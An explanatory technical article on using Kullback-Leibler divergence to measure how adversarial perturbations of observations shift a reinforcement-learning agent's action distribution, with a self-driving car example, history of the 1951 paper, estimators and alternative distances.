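# Kullback-Leibler divergence as a measure of how far an attack moves an agent's policy

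## Policies, attacks, and the divergence of Kullback and Leibler

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence), also called relative entropy, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It comes from mathematical statistics, where Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in *On Information and Sufficiency* (1951). In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, it is often applied to distributions over actions, because many trained agents assign a probability to each action they might take in a given situation. Tampering with such an agent, or with what it perceives, changes those probabilities, and the KL divergence measures by how much.

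Researchers use Kullback-Leibler divergence to search for the most disruptive tampering, to bound how much an attacker can reduce an agent's reward, and to train agents whose behaviour changes little under attack. These uses share a small set of terms, most of which predate the study of attacks.

### A car that brakes or accelerates

An agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For a self-driving car heading towards a wall at the end of a road, the state could be its speed and its distance from the wall. At each time step the car takes an action, which for simplicity is either to brake or to accelerate. At thirty metres from the wall and a given speed, the policy might assign a probability of 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to accelerating. Many training methods produce policies with some randomness, since an agent that never varies its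 actions can't find out what the alternatives would have brought.

After the action, the environment moves the car to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a) and gives it a reward R(s,a,s′). The reward might be one point for each tick of safe progress and a large negative number for a crash. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the car gets one point on each of three ticks, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

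A value function gives the agent's expected return. V(s) is that return from state s under the policy, and Q(s,a) is that return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Suppose that, thirty metres from the wall, braking has a Q of 5 and accelerating a Q of −20. Then V(s) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−20) = 2.5.

### What the attacker changes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger of false sensor readings with a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and drives into a wall because the coordinates are wrong. The paper models interference with an agent's sensors as a state-adversarial MDP, which is an ordinary MDP with an added adversary ν that takes the true state s and returns a false one, ŝ = ν(s).

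At each tick, the attacker observes s and shows the agent ŝ. The agent draws its action from π(·|ŝ), its policy's distribution for the state it believes it is in, but the environment moves on from the true s. Suppose the car is thirty metres from the wall, the attacker makes the sensor read thirty-five, and at thirty-five metres the policy puts 0.7 on braking and 0.3 on accelerating. The car now accelerates three times as often as it would without the attack, while the outcome still depends on the true distance of thirty metres. If the attacker targets only this decision, the expected return falls from 2.5 to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−20) = −2.5.

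Zhang and colleagues restrict the state ŝ that the attacker shows the agent to a perturbation set B(s), usually the states near s, such as those within the sensor's measurement error. In the car's case, B(s) could contain every reading within ε = 5 metres of the true value. They note that the problem can become trivial without such a limit. A claim that an agent withstands attack applies only to a particular B(s) and doesn't cover attackers who can show the agent states outside that set.

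Zhang and colleagues also assume that the adversary is deterministic, reacts only to the current state, and keeps the same rule throughout. Many published attacks meet these assumptions because they compute the false observation from the current input and a network with fixed weights. An attacker who waits for the right moment or adapts to the agent's earlier actions does not meet them, and Zhang and colleagues leave the formal analysis of that case to future work.

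Under these assumptions the expected return obeys a recursion much like the one for an ordinary MDP. Write Ṽ for the value function under attack. Then

Ṽ(s) = Σₐ π(a|ν(s)) · Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) · (R(s,a,s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)).

Only the policy receives the false state ŝ; the transition probabilities and the reward still depend on the true state s. For a fixed attacker, one can therefore merge π and ν into a single rule that maps true states to action probabilities. This rule is itself a policy, called the attacked policy, and the original π is called the clean policy. The two can be compared using a divergence between action distributions because π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) both describe how the agent acts when the true state is s, the first without the attack and the second with it.

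An agent that does well without an attacker may do very badly with one. Zhang and colleagues build a toy environment of three states in which the best policy without an attacker picks one definite action in each state. An adversary who always shows the agent the wrong state makes every one of those actions wrong, and the total reward is zero. A policy that acts at random in all three states does poorly without an attacker, but the same adversary cannot affect it, so it still earns some reward. Using a variant of such constructions, they prove that a random policy can beat every deterministic one in a state-adversarial MDP, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state at once. Because an optimal robust agent is not always well defined, designers have to work with a quantity they can control, such as the distance between clean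 and attacked action distributions.

False observations have relatives that call for other models. In a partially observable MDP the agent also sees the world imperfectly, but the observation errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas an adversary picks the worst error available. Attackers can also strike elsewhere:

- On the action: the agent decides to brake and the attacker substitutes another command on the way to the pedals, so that the distribution of executed actions changes while the policy does not.
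- On the reward: the attacker falsifies the score during training, and the agent learns a different policy from the one its designers wanted.
- On the dynamics: the attacker, or plain wear, alters the mass of the car or the grip of its tyres, which researchers model with a robust MDP, where the environment picks the worst transition probabilities from a set.
- On the parameters: the attacker edits the weights of the network that computes the policy, so that the same true observation yields different action probabilities.

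Comparing an agent's action distributions in a given state detects a change of parameters just as well as a false observation, but it doesn't detect a change in dynamics. A car on bald tyres has the same action probabilities as before, so the divergence is zero even though the car hits the wall.

### The divergence and how to compute it

For two distributions P and Q over the same set of actions, the KL divergence from P to Q is

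KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

The divergence is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's two probabilities. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, an integral over densities replaces the sum; the entry *Kullback–Leibler information* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives this general form. The base of the logarithm sets the unit, with the natural logarithm giving nats and the logarithm to base 2 giving bits (Verdú, 2024, *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*). One nat is about 1.44 bits.

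The car supplies the numbers.

| Action | Clean | Attacked | ln(clean/attacked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.251 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.099 |

With the clean policy's weights, KL(clean‖attacked) = 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.116 nats. With the attacked policy's weights and the signs of the logarithms reversed, KL(attacked‖clean) = −0.7 × 0.251 + 0.3 × 1.099 = 0.154 nats. The two values differ because the larger logarithm belongs to accelerating, which the attacked policy does three times as often, so that logarithm has three times the weight in the second sum. A reported KL divergence is therefore ambiguous unless its direction is given, and here the second value is about a third larger than the first. Zhang and colleagues use KL(clean‖attacked).

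A simpler measure of the same change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and it does not depend on which distribution comes first. Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation distance for a given KL divergence.

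The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = Q(a)/P(a) and averaging over P shows that the average of ln(Q/P) is at most the sum of the Q(a) minus the sum of the P(a), which is at most zero. The divergence is the average of ln(P/Q), so it is at least zero.

If an attack produces a divergence of zero, the agent acts in state s exactly as it would have acted on the true observation, but it may still act badly. For example, the random policy in the three-state environment ignores its observations, so its divergence is zero under every false observation.

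The divergence has no upper bound. If the clean policy gives some probability to an action and the attacked policy gives it none, KL(clean‖attacked) is infinite, because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. Suppose the clean car brakes with probability 0.9 and the attack makes it certain to brake. The total variation distance is only 0.1 and KL(attacked‖clean) is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, but KL(clean‖attacked) is infinite, because the attacked car never accelerates, as the clean car sometimes does.

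The KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people often call it "KL distance". A distance must be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and the car example shows that it can also violate the triangle inequality. Suppose a stronger attack moves the action probabilities to (0.5, 0.5). The divergence from the clean policy to this endpoint is 0.368 nats. The divergence from the clean policy to (0.7, 0.3) is 0.116 nats, and from there to (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.082, for a total of 0.199. In this example, measuring the attack in stages and adding the results would give little more than half of the direct divergence.

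### The paper of 1951

Kullback and Leibler were cryptanalysts, and their 1951 paper, eight pages in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics*, deals with the statistical problem of telling two hypotheses apart, not with agents. Kullback started as a high-school mathematics teacher and ended as a professor at George Washington University. According to Chance's *The Secret Career of Solomon Kullback*, he spent more than three decades in between breaking codes for the government. While he was an associate cryptanalyst in the army's Signal Intelligence Service, he wrote a technical paper, *Statistical Methods in Cryptanalysis*, that the government later declassified. The National Security Agency's own biography of Kullback dates the agency to 1952, when he became its head of research and development, so he must have worked for one of its predecessors in 1951. Some accounts nonetheless say the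 two men were working at the NSA when they devised their divergence.

Shannon had founded information theory three years earlier with a measure of information for messages. Kullback and Leibler generalized that measure to arbitrary probability spaces. According to Verdú, they saw that it mattered more for statistical inference than for compressing and transmitting data, the problems Shannon had worked on. They wrote that, to a statistician, two populations differ "according as to how difficult it is to discriminate between them" with the best test.

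Kullback and Leibler start with a single observation x and two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, about where it came from. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of H₁ after the observation equal the odds before it times the ratio f₁(x)/f₂(x), where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities (or densities) of x under each hypothesis. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so observing x changes the log-odds by ln(f₁(x)/f₂(x)). They took this change as the information in x for discriminating between the hypotheses. Its average when H₁ is true is their I(1:2), now written KL(P₁‖P₂).

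In the car example, let H₁ be "the sensor is under attack" and H₂ "the sensor is clean", and suppose an observer who knows the true distance watches what the car does. If the car accelerates, the log-odds of an attack rise by ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.099. If it brakes, they fall by 0.251. Under attack, the car accelerates 30 per cent of the time, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.154 nats per action, which is KL(attacked‖clean). When the sensor is clean, they fall by an average of 0.116 nats per action, which is KL(clean‖attacked).

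In 1951, Kullback and Leibler used the word "divergence" for the symmetric sum J(1,2) = I(1:2) + I(2:1), which is 0.270 nats for the car. They noted that Harold Jeffreys had already considered J for a different purpose, constructing prior probabilities that do not depend on the choice of parameters, and that the generalized distance of Mahalanobis was a special case of it. The name "divergence" later moved to the one-sided quantity I(1:2), and the sum became known as the Jeffreys divergence, so readers of older papers have to check which of the two an author means.

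Three properties from that early theory carry over directly to attacks on agents.

The divergence for two independent observations is the sum of the divergences for each, because their joint probability is a product and the logarithm of a product is a sum. Twenty independent decisions in the same state therefore give 20 × 0.154, or about 3.1 nats. Total variation is not additive. For two decisions it rises from 0.2 to 0.32, not to 0.4.

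A driving agent's decisions are not independent, since each action affects the next state, but the state-adversarial MDP keeps much of the simplicity of the independent case. The probability of a trajectory is a product of policy terms and transition terms. The transition terms are the same with and without the attack, because the world moves on from the true state in both cases, so they cancel in the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is then a sum of terms ln(π(a|ŝ)/π(a|s)), one for each time step. The divergence between attacked and clean trajectories is therefore the expected sum of the per-state divergences, with the expectation taken over the states that the attacked agent visits. In the opposite direction, it is taken over the states that the clean agent visits, which may be quite different.

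Kullback and Leibler proved that no statistical operation on a sample can increase its information for discriminating between two hypotheses, and that an operation preserves this information if and only if it yields a sufficient statistic. A statistic is sufficient when it keeps everything in the sample that bears on the choice between the hypotheses. R. A. Fisher introduced the concept, and Halmos and Savage had just made it rigorous and general.

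The paper closes with an example, which a blog post, *Kullback and Leibler* (2014), works through. An observation falls into one of four categories. Each category has probability 0.25 under hypothesis A, while under B the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. With logarithms to base 10, as in the post, J between A and B is 0.1986. If the observer learns only whether the observation fell into the first two categories or the last two, J drops to 0.1806. If the observer instead groups the first category with the third and the second with the fourth, J drops to 0.0176, less than a tenth of its original value.

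The entire loss of 0.018 comes from merging categories one and two, which have different ratios of probabilities, 0.25 to 0.50 and 0.25 to 0.30. Categories three and four have the same ratio, 0.25 to 0.10, so which of them occurred does not affect the odds, and merging them loses no information. Ghurye (1968), in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, later extended the result and showed that the loss always equals a conditional information. In this example, it is the information in knowing which of categories one and two occurred, given that one of them did.

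The theorem implies that logs can understate how far an attack moved the policy. If the car has four pedal settings and the log records only "brake" or "accelerate", the divergence computed from the log can be lower than the true divergence but not higher. A small figure from a coarse log is therefore weak evidence that the attack did little. The theorem also helps explain why researchers measure divergence at the action rather than at the sensor. If one reading is certainly thirty metres and another is certainly thirty-five, the two distributions do not overlap, so the divergence between them is infinite. It would also be infinite if the readings differed by one millimetre. The policy turns each reading into action probabilities, and the divergence reflects a change in behaviour only when it is computed from those probabilities.

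Other divergences share this second property. Verdú recounts that Csiszár extended the result on sufficiency to the f-divergences, a much wider family that also includes the total variation distance. Processing the data cannot increase any of them. The property is therefore a reason to trust the KL divergence, but hardly a reason to prefer it to other f-divergences. Additivity is a better reason to prefer it, at least for agents that act many times.

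**For small changes the divergence is quadratic.** Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the data respond to a small change in a parameter. Kullback and Leibler insisted that their concept of information was different, but showed that the two are related. If a parameter θ shifts by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, in either direction, is approximately half the Fisher information times δ².

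For an agent with two actions, take the probability p of braking as the parameter. Its Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 11.1 at p = 0.9. An attack that lowers p by 0.01 should then produce a divergence of about 0.00056 nats, and the exact values are 0.00052 and 0.00054 for the two directions. For the shift of 0.2 in the running example, the formula gives 0.222, far above both exact values, so it is accurate only for small shifts. In that range, halving the shift reduces the divergence to about a quarter. The same shift also produces a larger divergence when the agent is nearly certain. At p = 0.5 the Fisher information is only 4, so a shift of one percentage point produces about a third of the divergence it would at p = 0.9.

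### The other KL divergence in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also uses the KL divergence to train agents that are not under attack. Trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, improves a policy in a series of updates. At each update, it uses data collected by the old policy to estimate how good a new policy would be. The estimate becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one, so TRPO accepts only updates that keep the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the visited states, below a small limit.

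The KL divergence used in training compares the policy before and after an update, on the same observation. The divergence used to measure a sensor attack compares the same policy's action distributions on the true and false observations. Neither value determines the other. A training run may keep every update below 0.01 nats and still produce an agent whose action distribution shifts by several nats when the distance reading changes by a metre. A policy can also undergo large updates and end up barely responding to small errors in its input.

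The two uses do share mathematics. To bound the loss that an attacker can cause, Zhang and colleagues borrow tools from constrained policy optimization, a method that relates the difference in value between two policies to the divergence between them. Such a result holds whether a training step or a falsified sensor produced the second policy. An attack on the parameters brings the two uses even closer, since it also compares two sets of weights on the same true observation and differs from training only in who changed the weights.

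The same program can compute both divergences. Zhang and colleagues add their defence to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor of TRPO. PPO implementations commonly log the divergence between successive policies to check the size of each update. A curve labelled "KL" from such a run may show either divergence, and it is evidence of robustness only if one of the two distributions compared came from a perturbed observation.

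## Choosing the distance and computing it

Even when a reported divergence compares a clean action distribution with an attacked one, its value depends on which distribution comes first, the type of policy and how random the policy is. For some purposes, a different measure works better.

### Which distribution comes first

Suppose an agent always brakes when nobody interferes, and an attack makes it accelerate one time in a hundred. The probabilities of braking and accelerating are (1, 0) for the clean policy and (0.99, 0.01) for the attacked one. KL(clean‖attacked) is ln(1/0.99) = 0.01005 nats, because the clean policy never accelerates, so accelerating has no weight in the average. KL(attacked‖clean) is infinite because it contains the term 0.01 × ln(0.01/0). If the attack instead removes an action the agent used to take one time in a hundred, the two values swap. KL(clean‖attacked) is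 most sensitive to actions the agent loses, and KL(attacked‖clean) to actions it gains.

Zhang and colleagues penalise KL(clean‖attacked) in training, and *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) still gives the penalty in that direction. Zhang and colleagues' theory doesn't require this order, because it bounds the lost reward through the total variation distance, which is symmetric. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), holds whichever distribution comes first. Putting the clean policy first has a practical advantage, because the average then runs over the clean policy's actions, which stay the same whichever false observation one tries.

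Work that limits the attacker tends to put the attacked policy first in the divergence. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, look for the largest perturbation set that keeps the loss of return within a chosen tolerance. They estimate the damage on states that the clean agent visits. Because this estimate becomes unreliable when an attack changes behaviour a lot, they add a multiple of KL(attacked‖clean) to it, so such attacks use up more of the tolerance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) confines the perturbed distribution q to a ball D(q‖p) ≤ ε′ around a reference distribution p. If D is the KL divergence, the ball excludes every q that gives positive probability to something p rules out. The same direction suits detection, since KL(attacked‖clean) is the average amount by which each action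 raises the log-odds of an attack while one is under way.

Trained networks rarely output an exact zero, so in practice the infinite divergence becomes a finite one that depends on a very small probability. If the clean agent accelerates with probability 10⁻⁶ instead of 0, KL(attacked‖clean) is 0.082 nats. With 10⁻¹², it is 0.220 nats. Programmers often add a small constant to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. In a case like this one, the constant largely determines the result, so it should be reported along with the divergence.

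The direction of the divergence hardly matters for small changes in the policy, because both directions have the same quadratic approximation. It doesn't matter at all for two Gaussians with the same covariance. Chen and colleagues approximate their divergence with the Fisher information, and Zhang and colleagues assume a covariance that doesn't depend on the observation. So for a small perturbation of a PPO agent, they compute nearly the same quantity, although they write the divergence in opposite directions.

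### Discrete and Gaussian policies

A policy network for discrete actions outputs one score per action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Computing the divergence requires running the network on both the true and false observations, then evaluating the sum over actions. Working with log-probabilities throughout avoids rounding small probabilities to zero. Sampling is unnecessary unless the number of actions is enormous.

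For continuous actions, such as a steering command, the usual policy is a Gaussian whose mean comes from the network. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation on the true observation, and μ̂ and σ̂ for those on the false one. For a single action dimension,

KL(clean‖attacked) = ln(σ̂/σ) + (σ² + (μ̂ − μ)²)/(2σ̂²) − ½.

With several dimensions and independent noise in each, the total is the sum over dimensions. If the false observation leaves the standard deviation alone, the formula reduces to

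KL = (μ̂ − μ)²/(2σ²),

or half the squared mean shift over the variance. The total variation distance also has a closed form in this case, 2Φ(|μ̂ − μ|/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose an attack moves the mean steering command by 0.1. At σ = 0.2, the divergence is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125 nats and the total variation distance is 0.197. At σ = 0.05, they are 2.0 nats and 0.683. The mean command moves by the same amount in both cases, but the divergence is sixteen times as large at the smaller σ.

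The full formula is needed when the observation affects the standard deviation. If an attack doubles σ from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the mean unchanged, KL(clean‖attacked) is 0.318 nats and KL(attacked‖clean) is 0.807 nats. The reduced formula would give zero for both.

The divergence also grows with the number of action dimensions. If each of 80 actuators shifts by 0.1 at σ = 0.2, the divergence is 80 × 0.125 = 10 nats, while the total variation distance is 0.97, close to its maximum of 1. A comparison between a robot with 80 actuators and one with 3 should therefore give the divergence per dimension as well as the total.

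### A noisier policy has a lower divergence

Because σ² is in the denominator, doubling the noise level σ cuts the divergence to a quarter for the same mean shift. Training that rewards low divergence can therefore lower it by making the agent's actions more random, even if false observations still shift the mean as far as before. The improvement is partly real, because noise does dilute the attacker's influence. But noise also usually lowers the agent's clean return, meaning its return when nobody attacks it, so a divergence is hard to interpret unless the clean return is reported too.

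Standard training can push in the same direction without any penalty. PPO often includes an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that keeps the agent exploring. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that when the bonus uses the entropy of the Gaussian itself, it pushes ln σ upwards equally in every dimension, however large σ already is. Two policies they trained to make a simulated dog stand had nearly identical distributions of means, but their average ln σ differed by 0.600. Other things equal, the same shift in the mean would then produce about 3.3 times (e^1.2) as much divergence in the less noisy policy.

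Fixing σ stops training from raising it to lower the penalty only if σ is a constant or the penalty's gradient doesn't reach it. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes two common designs: the network outputs σ for each observation, or σ is a separate learned parameter, one per action dimension. In the second design, a false observation can't change σ, but training can still raise it. Zhang and colleagues write their PPO penalty as a function of the mean network's weights alone, so the penalty's gradient doesn't change σ. The reward and the entropy bonus can still change it during training. To compare two agents, one should therefore compute both divergences at a common σ, or report the mean shifts and the standard deviations separately.

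If the network does output σ, an attacker can target it directly. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark for agents that use a learned model of their environment, includes the policy's entropy among five quantities an attack can optimise. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on its covariance, not its mean.

In deployment, operators often switch off the exploration noise and execute the mean action. The σ in the formula then describes noise the agent no longer has, so the shift in the mean is a more accurate measure of how far the attack moves the agent's behavior.

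### Squashed and clipped actions

A Gaussian can produce any real number, but actions such as steering angles are bounded. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a widely used training algorithm, draws u from a Gaussian and executes a = tanh(u), which lies between −1 and 1. The density of a is the Gaussian density of u divided by 1 − tanh²(u). For a given action, this divisor is the same under the clean and the attacked policy, so it cancels in the ratio of the two densities. The divergence between the executed actions therefore equals the divergence between the Gaussians, as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* shows in a footnote, and one can compute it with the Gaussian formula, ignoring the tanh. The same argument works for any invertible map, and *FLAG* (2026) notes that such a map also preserves the total variation distance.

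Because of this invariance, the divergence can be large even when the executed actions barely change. Suppose an attack moves the mean of u from 3 to 4 at σ = 0.5. The divergence is 2.0 nats, as large as in the steadier steering example. But tanh is almost flat in this range, so the average executed action moves by only about 0.007 on a scale from −1 to 1, which would hardly affect the car's steering. An observer with precise enough instruments could still tell the two policies apart.

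Clipping, by contrast, makes the machine execute 1 whenever u exceeds 1 and −1 whenever u is below −1. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (2018) gives the resulting distribution, which follows the Gaussian density between the bounds and puts the remaining probability on the bounds themselves. Clipping merges many values of u into one action, so by Kullback and Leibler's theorem it can lower the divergence but can't raise it. If an attack moves the mean of u from 1.5 to 1.6 at σ = 0.2, the Gaussian formula gives a divergence of 0.125 nats. After clipping, both policies execute an action of exactly 1 over 99 per cent of the time, and the divergence between executed actions is 0.0047 nats.

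Such cases occur in practice. He and colleagues trained a clipped Gaussian policy to make a simulated body with 80 muscles walk, and 82 per cent of the policy's means lay outside the range that the muscles could execute. For a policy like that, the Gaussian formula gives an upper limit on the divergence between executed actions, and the limit may be far above the true value.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

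The KL divergence between some policies, such as mixtures of several Gaussians, has no closed formula. If one can evaluate the probability or density of any action, one can estimate the divergence by drawing actions from the first distribution, P, and averaging a function of P(a) and Q(a). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) compares three such functions. The car that brakes with probability 0.9, or 0.7 under attack, shows how they differ. Its exact KL(clean‖attacked) is 0.116 nats.

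| Estimate from one sampled action | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ln(P/Q) | 0.116 | 0.405 |
| ln(P/Q) + Q/P − 1 | 0.116 | 0.262 |
| ½(ln(P/Q))² | 0.089 | 0.172 |

The plain log-ratio is right on average but noisy, and a single sample can be negative. Getting its standard error down to a tenth of the true value takes about 1,200 samples. Adding Q/P − 1, which averages zero, removes some of the noise and reduces that number to about 500. The squared version is the least noisy, but here its average is almost a quarter too low, and more samples don't correct that. In Tang and Munos's experiment, the squared estimate likewise beat the plain one at small sample sizes and fell behind at large ones.

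The correction Q/P − 1 can also increase the variance. Suppose the clean agent brakes with probability 0.999 and otherwise accelerates, while the attacked agent does each with probability 0.5. KL(clean‖attacked) is then 0.685 nats. The plain log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.22 per sample, but the corrected version has one of 15.6, because Q/P is 500 on the rare occasions when the clean agent accelerates. In a run of 1,000 samples, there is a 37 per cent chance that the clean agent never accelerates, in which case the corrected estimate is 0.19 nats. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports extremely large variance for the corrected estimator on some prompts. An attack on a confident agent creates these conditions, so it makes sense to compute both versions and distrust the result if they disagree.

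Searching for a perturbation, or training against one, also requires the gradient of the divergence. Tang and Munos show that differentiating a sampled estimate usually gives the wrong gradient, because the distribution that produces the samples also changes with the parameters. For an attacker who varies the false observation ŝ, whether this is a problem depends on the direction of the divergence. In KL(clean‖attacked), the samples come from the clean policy, which doesn't depend on ŝ, so differentiating the estimate is safe. In KL(attacked‖clean), they come from the attacked policy, which does. The gradient of the plain log-ratio then averages zero, so the search moves at random. The gradient of the corrected estimate is, on average, that of KL(clean‖attacked), so the program optimises the wrong divergence. The squared estimate has the correct gradient, although its value is biased.

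An outside observer may have only a record of the agent's actions. The divergence of the observed action frequencies from a known clean policy is too high on average, because random fluctuation alone makes the frequencies differ from the true probabilities. *Two-dimensional Parallel Tempering for Constrained Optimization* (2025) derives an error of about (k − 1)/(2t) nats for k possible actions and t independent samples. An agent with 18 actions, observed 100 times in the same situation, shows about 0.085 nats even without an attack. Correlation between samples multiplies the error by the number of steps over which the correlation lasts. The observer has to subtract this error before treating a positive figure as a sign of tampering. In the opposite direction, KL(clean‖observed) is infinite if the record lacks any action that the clean policy sometimes takes.

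### Deterministic policies

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous control, trains a policy that outputs a single action for each observation. If an attack changes that action at all, the action distributions with and without the attack don't overlap. The KL divergence is then infinite and the total variation distance is 1, whether a steering command changes slightly or goes from full left to full right. Zhang and colleagues call the total variation distance "malformed" here.

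They fix this by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each action. The two distributions then overlap, and the formulas for Gaussians with equal variance apply. If d is the distance between the two actions, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²). Their Theorem 6 gives the total variation distance as √(2/π) · d/σ plus terms of order d³.

The coefficient √(2/π), about 0.80, is twice what the usual definition of total variation gives, because the proof integrates the absolute difference of the two densities over all actions without halving the result. That integral equals 2(2Φ(d/2σ) − 1), and the first term of its expansion is √(2/π) · d/σ. Halving it gives a coefficient of 1/√(2π), about 0.40. For d = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, the theorem gives 0.399, about twice the correct value of 0.197. With the same d and σ = 0.05, it gives 1.6, although total variation never exceeds 1.

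The same paper uses the halved definition in the proof of its bound on lost reward. Inserting Theorem 6 into that bound gives a valid limit twice as high as necessary. The discrepancy is harmless in training, because a constant factor only rescales the penalty weight. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues penalise d itself, whereas their PPO penalty grows with the square of the mean shift.

The size of the divergence depends on the designer's choice of σ. A shift of 0.1 gives 0.125 nats at σ = 0.2 but 0.005 nats at σ = 1. Any guarantee derived from the smoothed distributions applies only to an agent that actually adds the noise to its actions. A report on a deterministic agent should therefore give d, and include σ with any divergence it mentions.

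Deep Q-networks (DQN) are deterministic too, but they pick the highest-valued action from a finite list, so the total variation distance is 0 if the attack leaves the choice unchanged and 1 if it doesn't. Adding noise to the action makes no sense when the options are discrete, such as "left" and "fire", and Zhang and colleagues don't do it. Their penalty for DQN applies to the action values and keeps the preferred action's value the highest under perturbation.

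### Total variation, Wasserstein and the largest log-ratio

The next table applies the main candidates to the same examples. The Wasserstein distance needs a distance between actions. For the car, the table uses a distance of 1 between braking and accelerating. The last column gives the largest value of ln(attacked/clean) over all actions.

| Clean → attacked | KL(clean‖attacked) | KL(attacked‖clean) | Total variation | Wasserstein | Largest log-ratio |
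|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) → (0.7, 0.3) | 0.116 | 0.154 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.099 |
| (1, 0) → (0.99, 0.01) | 0.010 | ∞ | 0.01 | 0.01 | ∞ |
| Gaussian, shift 0.1, σ = 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.197 | 0.1 | ∞ |
| Gaussian, shift 0.1, σ = 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.683 | 0.1 | ∞ |
| Deterministic, shift 0.1 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | ∞ |

Total variation is always finite and has a plain meaning in terms of probabilities. Theoretical results also tend to be stated in it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) derives bounds on lost return for three training methods, and total variation appears in all of them. However, total variation saturates when the change is large. Gaussian shifts of ten and twenty standard deviations both give a value of almost exactly 1, so a search that tries to increase it has almost no gradient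 to follow. The KL divergence rises from 50 to 200 nats over the same range. It is also easier to compute for most pairs of distributions, and Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound on the total variation. This bound is loose for large changes. For a Gaussian shift with a KL divergence of 2 nats, the bound is 1, which is already the maximum possible total variation, while the true value is 0.683.

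Neither measure accounts for how similar two actions are. For a deterministic agent, both give the same value to an attack that turns the wheel by one degree and an attack that turns it by forty. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 1 degree in the first case and 40 in the second, and the policy needs no added noise. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that for Gaussians with a shared covariance it equals the distance between the means, so a policy can't lower it by increasing σ. After a tanh the distance has no closed form, but squashing can't increase it. In the example where the mean of u moves from 3 to 4, the Wasserstein distance between executed actions is about 0.007, which is a far better guide to what the car does than the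 KL divergence of 2.0 nats.

The Wasserstein distance has the drawback of depending on units. Changing degrees to radians changes its value, and if a policy controls both steering and throttle, someone must decide how many degrees equal how much throttle. Using it also assumes that similar actions have similar effects, which can fail when one degree of steering determines whether a wheel stays on the road. Chen and colleagues rely on this assumption in one of their proofs, which requires that the environment's response change only in proportion to the change in action. They concede that continuous control tasks often violate this condition.

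The KL divergence is an average, so it guarantees nothing about an individual action. The largest log-ratio, also known as the Rényi divergence of infinite order, limits how much more likely the attack can make any action. For the car it is ln 3, so no action becomes more than three times as likely as before. This measure is too strict to be useful for ordinary Gaussian policies because, with equal variances, any shift of the mean makes the log-ratio grow without limit in the tail. Clipping the actions makes the largest log-ratio finite. If the mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at σ = 0.2 and the machine clips at ±1, it is 2.47, but it occurs at steering fully to one side, which either policy does fewer than four times in a million. Rényi divergences of finite order α lie in between and, for Gaussians with equal variance, are α times the KL divergence.

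| Purpose | Suitable measure | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty for a policy with random actions | KL(clean‖attacked) | Keep the penalty from raising σ |
| Bound on lost return | Total variation, or KL through Pinsker's inequality | Check whether the definition includes the factor of one half |
| Limit on the attacker, or forecast of detection | KL(attacked‖clean) | Infinite if the attack introduces a new action |
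| Comparison of agents with different noise, or without any | Wasserstein distance, or the mean shift | Depends on the units of the action |
| Agent that picks the highest-valued action from a list | Total variation: does the choice change? | Doesn't show how close the choice was |
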